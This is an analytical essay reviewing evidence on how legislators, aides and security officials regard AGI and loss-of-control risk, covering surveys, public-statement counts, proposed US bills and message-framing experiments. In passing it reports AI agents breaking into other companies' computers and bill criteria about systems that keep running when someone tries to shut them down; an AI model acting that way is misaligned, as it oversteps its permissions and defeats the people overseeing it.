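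The sample size could not ensure that the audience "was not overly biased in either direction", which is why the institute chose it, according to the foreword. Surveying a thousand people from the same networks would have produced more precise figures with the same bias.

The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and was a partner in it, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which has no such campaign, helped with the questions and analysis. Funding may still have influenced which subjects the survey covered and who agreed to take part.

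All of this probably makes respondents more worried about AI than national security officials in general, and more likely to expect AGI soon. The low estimates of extinction risk are therefore among the survey's more credible results. If most people who work on AI risk put the chance below 1 percent, their less involved colleagues are unlikely to put it much higher.

The survey opened soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a powerful new model, and closed on 15 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI system had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. The median estimate of a 33 percent chance of AI outside human control therefore predates both disclosures. Many respondents would probably give a higher figure now, but no one has surveyed them again.

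A sample like this may have been the only practical choice. Mauro quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey, as saying her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach in the past. The project's page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, says there is limited research on how national security actors see AGI.

### Congress and its staff

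Nobody appears to have published a survey of a representative sample of members of Congress on when they expect AGI or how likely they think a loss of control is. Of the institute's respondents with government experience, 17 percent (about 16 people) had worked in or for Congress. Other work has tried to infer members' views from their public statements, as *What Washington Says About AGI* does with the help of AI models, but this method misses views that members keep private.

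When members do talk about AI, their worries vary. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House subcommittee's roundtable that April. One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive government data, another asked about pornographic images of real people, and a third feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force. The discussion also turned to existential fears. The third member's worry is almost the opposite of the practitioners', some of whom would worry more about human control if commanders had more freedom to use AI for killing.

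Surveys of congressional staff are more common, but they mostly cover the politics of AI. In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior aides which bills were likely to pass in the current Congress. Eleven percent expected a federal AI framework to pass, compared with 43 percent for protections for children online and 37 percent for a law on cryptocurrency markets. Among Democrats, 5 percent expected the AI framework to pass, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

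These surveys are small. An earlier edition, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), had 85 respondents, including chiefs of staff and legislative directors, so each person counted for more than one percentage point. But 11 percent is low enough that sampling error hardly matters. Most of the aides in the April survey also did not expect AI to be a top issue for voters, which gave them a second reason to work on other issues, whatever they believed about AGI.

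The result is also weak evidence about support for rules on AGI. A federal framework could mean strict safety tests or a light national rule that stops states from passing stricter ones. Aides may have expected it to fail because the parties disagree about which it should be.

Many aides seem to want a compromise in that dispute. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 57 percent of congressional aides supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation of AI, with almost no difference between the parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) notes that the White House and some congressional leaders were supporting a move to block state rules at the time. The word "reasonable" makes the option easy to choose, and someone could choose it only because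 of concerns about deepfakes or privacy.

Much larger surveys are possible. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins 2026) reports that the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. The published result covers their use of AI, not their fears about it. Twenty-seven percent said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Adding one question about AGI to a survey of that size would probably reveal more about what federal policymakers believe than everything else published so far.

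### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence of how officials' opinions change is older and comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports two surveys of random samples of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Both surveys used the same questions, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them.

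Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent in that year, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other causes, and the two samples contained different people. But the size of the change suggests that a product officials could see and use changed their minds much more than years of forecasts had.

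Democrats and Republicans expected fairly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what government should do. Better information about the danger may therefore not be enough to produce laws, because officials who agree on a risk can still disagree about regulation.

Hatz and colleagues asked about 17 effects of AI, none of which was loss of control or extinction. The closest was probably war between great powers, which 56 percent of respondents expected AI to make more likely. The survey therefore shows that local officials had become more worried about AI, but not whether they were thinking of AGI.

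Fifty-seven percent of respondents thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and slightly more than half felt too poorly informed to make any. These answers are more than three years old, and disputes over data centres since then have probably changed at least the first.

### British parliamentarians

British members of Parliament were also unsure of their knowledge of AI in 2023. That May, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 108 MPs for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI and only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. In later research for Appraise, YouGov asked more than 100 MPs which uses of AI they trusted. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 67 percent were uncomfortable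 with the spread of AI-generated content. The published results of both surveys are much more about jobs, fairness and particular uses of AI than about AGI.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, has talked to parliamentarians directly about extinction in briefings it began offering in September 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that 126 of the group's first 140 briefings were for parliamentarians themselves and 14 were for staff alone. Forty-two percent of the sample were MPs, 35 percent were members of the House of Lords, and 22 percent sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

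By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's statement, according to a version of the same account, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. This suggests that some politicians had said nothing about the danger because nobody had explained it to them, rather than because they had considered it and disagreed. But politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are more open to the subject than most, and the campaigners' own account is not an independent measure of what those politicians believed before or afterwards.

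Signing a statement also takes less effort than working on a law. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment that would require a minister to report on the causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, including some who had signed the statement.

### What experts said at the Capitol

Where surveys are missing, records of expert discussions can at least show what arguments officials hear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting the federation held in the US Capitol in September 2025. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups took part, including two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu.

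Participants disagreed about what AGI means. One speaker described it as "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power, and another as AI that can automate AI research. Participants also doubted individual forecasts, which had often been wrong, but several pointed out that experts' predicted dates for AGI had kept getting earlier. Some sceptics thought AGI was too distant, or the idea too confused, to deserve sustained attention from policymakers.

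According to the federation, participants still broadly agreed that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive makes early planning more important. Like Sarma and colleagues, they favoured "no-regrets" actions that would be useful whenever it arrives, such as war games, government teams that can test AI systems, and a central office to coordinate intelligence on AI risks. Most participants did not want a state-run project to build AGI, like the one that built the atomic bomb, because private companies do most of the work and much of it is open.

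They also thought that government efforts were fragmented and dealt mostly with current AI systems. This matches what the security practitioners said several months later about slow institutions and missing expertise. The Future of Life Institute funded both sources, so they are not fully independent.

A meeting is also a poor way to measure opinion. Nobody took a vote, and the federation wrote the summary. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers can't tell whether a worried remark came from an official or a campaigner. "Broad agreement" might mean that 75 of the 80 participants agreed, or that no one contradicted a few confident speakers.

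### Disbelief or other priorities

National security practitioners who work on AI expect AGI soon and see a real chance of losing control of it, so disbelief mostly doesn't explain why AGI risk ranks low for them. However, they doubt that a loss of control would kill very many people, and they have little faith in their institutions' ability to respond. They also want the benefits of AI, so believing the forecasts doesn't lead them to a single policy.

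For most other officials, the evidence is too thin to choose between the two explanations. Congressional aides have told pollsters that voters would not put AI first and that a federal AI law was unlikely to pass. Local officials and British MPs said they knew too little about AI, and many local officials did not expect to make decisions about it. No representative survey of these groups covers both when they expect AGI to arrive and how they rank it against their other work. There also seems to be no comparable survey of officials in China or the rest of Europe, or of foreign-policy experts as a separate group, although 28 percent of the practitioners named diplomacy as an area of expertise.

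The practitioners' descriptions of their colleagues suggest that officials who don't work on AI are more sceptical of short timelines or haven't thought about them. If so, the policy community contains a small group that believes the forecasts and a much larger one that has never had to form an opinion. AGI risk would then rank low for different reasons in the two groups, and giving the specialists even shorter forecasts would change very little.

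Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could choose congressional aides at random, ask each when they expect AGI and with what probability, and then ask how they would divide 100 hours of their office's time among ten issues, including AGI risk. If aides who expect AGI by 2032 gave the risk far more hours than those who expect it in 2060, convincing more aides of the early forecasts might raise its priority. If both groups gave it two hours, the main obstacle would be something other than disbelief in those forecasts.

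## What politicians say in public, and what holds them back

Members of Congress rarely answer surveys about AGI, but researchers can count what they say publicly in speeches, hearings and bills. By mid-2026, fewer than one member in ten had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. The counts can't show why the others had not. A silent member might doubt the forecasts, have more urgent work, never have heard the argument, or be worried in private but afraid of looking foolish.

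### Counting who talks about AGI

For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger used Anthropic's AI model Claude to search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

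The blogger names 21 members who take AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats. Seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, talk about AGI mostly as a race against China. Nancy Mace, a Republican representative from South Carolina, said that if America fell behind, all other risks would "seem tame by comparison". A politician can therefore take AGI seriously and mainly fear that someone else will build it first. The members who worry most about humanity as a whole are mostly Democrats.

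This kind of scoring is least reliable when very few people have the trait. Suppose 20 of 535 members take AGI seriously, and the model picks out 18 of them but also wrongly picks 2 percent of the other 515. Then 10 of the 28 names on its list would be wrong. The blogger checked many of the quotations and found few that were made up, but described the scores as noisy. One reader added that a politician can say she is concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill on it.

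A later count is higher. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay, the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, reports that about 40 current members had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, nearly half of them Republicans. The two counts are compatible because a member can discuss AGI without taking it seriously.

The essay also claims that the number grew from a handful in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. These figures are inconsistent. Growth from five members to 40 in about 41 months is three doublings, or one every 14 months. If five had doubled every 5.5 months, the total would have passed the size of Congress by spring 2026. The faster rate may describe only a recent period, and even then it is weak evidence of how many members will speak next year.

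Members' views on AI in general look much more partisan. The journalist Anusha Mathur read the statements and bills of 256 members and sorted them by hand for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15 percent of either party took the opposite view from their colleagues. These views were about regulation, data centres, privacy and jobs, on which the parties have mostly settled their positions. Neither party has had to settle its position on AGI because so few members talk about it.

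Keyword counts can also miss warnings that use different words. CeSIA searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, which came mostly from civil-society groups, for exact terms. It found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader then used an AI model to search every submission by meaning and found 108, or 7 percent, that raised loss of control or something similar. One of these used none of the search terms but warned of AI that its developers could not reliably predict or correct. CeSIA's head re-examined 64 submissions that CeSIA's own tool had flagged and judged that only about nine described a danger to humanity's existence. The share of submissions about AGI risk was therefore 0.1, 0.6 or 7 percent, depending on what was counted.

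Nobody seems to have published comparable counts for the British or European parliaments, or a full count of American hearings and bills that mention AGI. For Britain, the closest substitute is the list of parliamentarians who have backed ControlAI's statement. The essay reports that one ControlAI employee, working alone in Canada, persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to sign a similar statement and prompted a series of parliamentary hearings. At their last meeting on AI, ministers of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, focused mostly on child safety and left loss of control out of their declaration.

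### The bills, and how far they got

Sanders has gone furthest. On 3 September he demanded an outright ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to do so. Three weeks later, he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published the bill. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would permanently ban AI that exceeds human thinking across fields or could destroy humanity. Companies would also have to stop developing advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then get its approval before releasing a system.

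The ban's threshold is unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without permission, and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face's computers that July. Unless a system has to meet several criteria, the ban might cover models that companies already use.

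Other members have proposed less drastic measures, often with a co-sponsor from the other party. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, want the government to test the most advanced systems for loss of control before companies release them. Their bill predates the break-ins of July 2026, and Hawley backed it while his own party's administration was pushing for less regulation.

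| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require tests for loss of control and deceptive behaviour before release, with penalties | The sponsors asked Senate leaders for a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require incident reports and independent audits, and allow emergency orders to suspend a model | Eleven co-sponsors from both parties |
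| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and allow the government to order it | Lieu planned to push for it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until rules exist | In committee in both chambers |
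| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist | Khanna had yet to introduce it in November |

None of these bills appears to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate by early December. In June the newsletter Transformer assessed Obernolte and Trahan's bill under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that the House would do nothing on AI before the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote the same week that the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

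Congress can act on AI when members agree on the problem. The House voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which blocks the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance legislation on building permits that also addresses how data centres affect electricity bills. Voters had just shown that they cared about data centres, and senators could hope to offer them lower bills.

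Members of Congress have not agreed on what a law about AGI should contain. By early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on the core ideas, or on whether federal rules should replace state rules. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

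### What insiders say about holding back

According to the Overton-window explanation, many politicians and advocates take AGI risk seriously but fear that saying so would make them look extreme. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from people whose job is to talk to politicians.

In 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked readers to imagine how a warning about AGI sounds to a senior policymaker. Her morning begins with a land war in Europe, the risk of inflation, rising tension between America and China, and a classified briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that something like a god will arrive in two years and kill everyone unless she acts now. Clark called this kind of policy work "eschatological", meaning concerned with the end of the world, and thought that people who do it often don't notice how crazy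 they sound.

Clark also pointed out that the policymaker would gain little by agreeing. If she succeeds, she will have prevented a disaster that most people never knew about and many of the rest never believed in. When she asks the young expert whether her policy worked, he will say it was the bare minimum and bought a little time, and other experts will tell her he is wrong. Embarrassment is therefore only part of Clark's account. A policymaker with no fear of ridicule would still have to deal with the war and inflation, and nobody could tell her whether she had helped.

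Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts much more of the blame on advocates. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025), he recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that AI would start improving itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years.

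Soares was then about to publish a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Some elected officials praised it to him in private, but no member of Congress would endorse it publicly. National security professionals were more willing to do so. Of the roughly seven whom Soares and his colleagues approached, five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. People who agree to read such a book are probably more open to its argument than their colleagues, but this selection effect doesn't as easily explain why some officials praised the book and then declined to be quoted.

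CeSIA's head admits that he has held back too. His organisation once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. He also describes a joint submission that about ten civil-society groups made to an international consultation. Most of the groups had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA argued for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks.

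He describes politicians quite differently. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums did not know that serious people see a large problem. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, ministers' advisers accepted that it mattered for cybersecurity but asked him whether the rest was "just hype". Neither group was hiding a belief, since the first had never heard the argument and the second doubted it.

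### Telling self-censorship from disbelief

The theory of nondecision-making predicts that worried people will say more in private than in public. Soares's dinner and the reactions to his book fit this, but they concern a handful of unnamed officials. The best evidence is about advocates. CeSIA's head compared what think-tank staff told him privately with what they published, and found that almost all of those who talked freely to him about existential risk obscured it in public.

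Private remarks can also mislead, because a politician at dinner with people who fear superintelligence has a reason to agree with them. Some of Soares's critics told him that the officials he met were probably saying what their supporters wanted to hear. If so, politicians do speak differently in private and in public, but they are less sincere in private.

Coded wording is another possible sign. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause human extinction. One of them, a friend of his, later took the veto as proof that the bill was already slightly too controversial. Prominent Republicans such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had attacked AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, and Soares, by contrast, thought the mild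 reporting rule had encouraged them to see it that way. He argued that people who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports.

Soares concedes that this history supports either reading. His friend's reading is perhaps stronger on whether the bill could pass, because a harsher version would have been easier to attack, and the companies that opposed the mild version had no reason to like a harsher one more. Soares has a better case about the public debate, because a bill that never mentions extinction cannot make anyone think about it.

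Politicians can also use vague wording simply to build a coalition. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would let the government suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A Republican thinking of a cyberattack on the power grid and a Democrat thinking of human extinction can both support that phrase without concealing their views.

Mathur found a milder kind of caution. She had first classed a dozen more Democrats as critical of AI, but when she checked with their offices by email, anxious staff told her that "critical" was too simple. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had said at a roundtable that Congress risked "a revolution" if it did not deal with AI's effects, but his reply to Mathur praised "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs. Only one Democrat objected to being called positive. These offices clearly did not want to seem hostile to AI, although their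 worry was about AI in general and they may also have thought the label inaccurate.

Nondecision-making theory also predicts a sudden change once a few respected people speak. Suppose ten senators are all privately worried. The first will speak regardless, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten soon speak. But if the second senator waits for two colleagues instead of one, the first will remain alone, even though all ten hold the same opinions as before. Self-censorship can therefore last for years and then end within weeks. Politicians who doubted the danger would instead change their minds as evidence arrived, whether or not any colleague had spoken first.

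Several politicians did speak out first in 2025, but no such rush followed. That June, at a hearing of a House committee on competition with China, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix*, a film about machines that enslave humanity, and warned of a rogue AI army. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whose account Zvi quotes in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI in the history of Congress. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". A forum post from the same week, *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (2025), described the Overton window in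 Washington as shifting rapidly.

Speaking out does not seem to have harmed any of these members, yet a year later only about 40 of their colleagues had joined them in discussing the subject in public. Most of the others may have needed to see many more people go first, but the simpler explanation is that most of them were not secretly worried.

The change in September 2026 was much faster. Solender describes several bipartisan efforts that began within about a week of warnings by current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. Khanna co-sponsored the Sanders bill, and Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, based his own plan on it. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, had spoken at an April roundtable about AI in the war with Iran, AI's energy use and the climate, according to Rep. Min's office. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence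 Ban* that after the midterms, Ansari called for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Ansari may have held this view in April and felt able to voice it only after Sanders did. But AI agents also attacked real companies in the meantime, which is a good reason to change one's mind. The attacks and Sanders's statement came within weeks of each other, so the speed of the change doesn't show which explanation is right. Interviews might, if enough members were willing to say what they believed in the spring. A new count would at least show how many have spoken since, and *What Washington Says About AGI* estimates that rerunning the whole analysis would cost roughly $300.

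### Where the limits of respectable opinion now lie

American politicians can now talk about superintelligence without seeming eccentric, but those who use the word don't necessarily accept the danger. Donald Trump told the UN in September that he preferred "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that whoever won superintelligence would win. He also called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax.

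Elsewhere the term "AGI" may still be a problem. The essay on political will cites Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, who found after a summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles thought it slightly discrediting to talk about very powerful AI, because they saw AGI as an American imperialist idea. An official who avoids the term for that reason may be protecting her reputation, or may sincerely distrust American companies.

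In Washington, rules on AI seem to be politically acceptable, but prohibition does not. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but it did not endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach". A senator who sees that even a sympathetic group did not back the ban has some reason to think it is politically unacceptable, though the group may just think the ban is bad policy. Independent audits and incident reports have sponsors from both parties, and supporting them does not seem to embarrass anyone.

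### Members with other reasons for silence

Many members of Congress who say nothing about AGI risk may be busy with other issues rather than hiding their views. While some members discussed AI at the April roundtable, others were debating the war with Iran, government surveillance powers and funding for the Department of Homeland Security. Each of those subjects involved a war or a deadline.

Other politicians disagree and say so publicly. Republicans openly told Mathur that they wanted less government involvement in AI, and Johnson said on television that Congress should not smother American innovation. Fear of looking extreme cannot explain a position that politicians are happy to defend in public. It also explains little about the seven members who discuss AGI mainly as a race, since they already use the term but focus on a different danger. Some Democrats may be quiet because of money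 from the AI industry. Casar told Politico that his party could not let "the AI money silence us", according to *AI's economic reckoning*.

Most people who blame self-censorship have an interest in that explanation. Soares wanted readers to speak more bluntly and to order his book. CeSIA's head wants funders to pay for more advocacy, which his own think tank does, and he tells readers to discount his argument for that reason. Campaigning should work quickly and cheaply if politicians are already worried and only need permission to speak, but it will be much harder if they have looked at the forecasts and chosen to spend their time on other things. Clark, whose company sells AI and would have to obey the rules, has a different interest, and he gave embarrassment a smaller role.

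Advocates' accounts are most convincing when they reflect badly on the speaker. CeSIA's head had no reason to invent the story of deleting his own warnings, and it shows that at least some advocates have softened what they tell governments. That could keep politicians uninformed even if no politician is afraid to speak, because an official who reads ten submissions with no mention of danger will reasonably conclude that the experts are not very worried.

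## Experiments on how AI risk is framed

Advocates who leave extinction out of what they tell governments assume that mentioning it would lose them their audience, while Soares assumes it wouldn't. Researchers can test these assumptions by varying what people read and comparing their reactions. The main experiments on AI measure very different reactions, from choosing between slogans to clicking a link in an email. They were also done before the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

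### What people say would make them act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran the message test in which extinction came last of six themes. They wrote three messages for each theme: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The 1,063 American respondents each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a local representative.

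Pollsters call this technique maximum difference scaling. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best and rarely as the worst. Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well, with roughly equal scores. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk performed worst across all demographics, but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

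The three messages about weapons of mass destruction scored somewhere in the middle, above the three about extinction, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Misuse of AI involving such weapons is part of AGI risk, so the test doesn't show that every message about AGI risk fails.

The scores are also purely relative. If every respondent would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages but slightly preferred the ones about jobs, extinction would come last even though it would get as many signatures as the others. The ranking could look the same if none of the messages would get anyone to sign. Respondents didn't have to do anything, and there was no comparison group that saw no message, so even the highest-ranked messages may not have made people more likely to act. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give some reason to doubt that messages about jobs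 would do so. Participants cared a lot about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could drag down a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where a first-person line about an AI therapist did very badly. Without that line, people picked the mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. The extinction messages might also have done better if they had been better written.

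Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which had already surveyed five countries to find the themes and audiences easiest to mobilise. His co-authors include staff of Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All of them want rules against catastrophic AI risks, so they had no reason to downplay extinction. But they describe the test as validating an argument they had already made for starting with everyday harms, and they wrote both sets of messages it compared.

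Other research suggests that people can respond strongly to future dangers if the story is concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that a hypothetical story about one identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent was more compelling than stories taken from news reports. However, Trippenbach and colleagues found that plain statements of risk did better than emotional stories in messages about both jobs and children. The results may differ because a story needs more than a sentence or two to work, but neither experiment tested that.

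Which theme wins also depends on which themes a study includes. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include one about drones or robots that fight without human oversight. But AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in research by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

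Some critics think extinction risk gets too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

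Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that stories of AI catastrophe raised concern, and tested whether they also distract ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online studies in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

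Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
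| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. If none of the effects were real, 69 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce three or four false positives on average. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is also fairly small, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point while the rest didn't change their answers. When Study 3 repeated the question about catastrophe on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 and was not statistically significant after the correction.

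The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which was not quite significant after the correction. Study 3 had more participants and showed a slight rise, so the fall was probably due to chance. But Study 3 included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one of each kind. There could still be a small distraction effect in Britain.

Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That would be consistent with insensitivity to the size of a harm, although a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate a catastrophe far above anything else.

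These results are strong evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about deepfakes. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a participant could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a legislature has a limited number of days. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, nine on present harms and one on loss of control, and news about extinction makes it want four on loss of control. Unless it has time for three more hearings, it will have to cut three on present harms, even though its members are as worried about those harms as before.

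*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, contrasting Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Survey ratings can't settle that argument, so researchers would have to count hearings, grants and staff before and after a surge of interest in extinction risk.

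Crowding out could also run the other way, with stories about jobs, children and data centres using up time that politicians would otherwise give to AGI risk. This possibility is more important for explaining why AGI risk ranks low, but Hoes and Gilardi's article is little help here because it concentrates on the effects of existential-risk stories. Individuals can probably hold both kinds of worry in this case too, but legislators may not have time to address both.

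### Getting a legislator to click

An older study by two political scientists is unusually useful because officials rarely take part in experiments. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. The emails also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on a link to further material, and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

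Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the plain emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These increases are relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to a plain email, about 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. The ethical and competitive versions of the email did equally well. Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI.

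The study dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* mentions two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom the police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Neither is about losing control of AI. Clicking is also a small commitment, and an aide may have clicked for a legislator who never saw the email.

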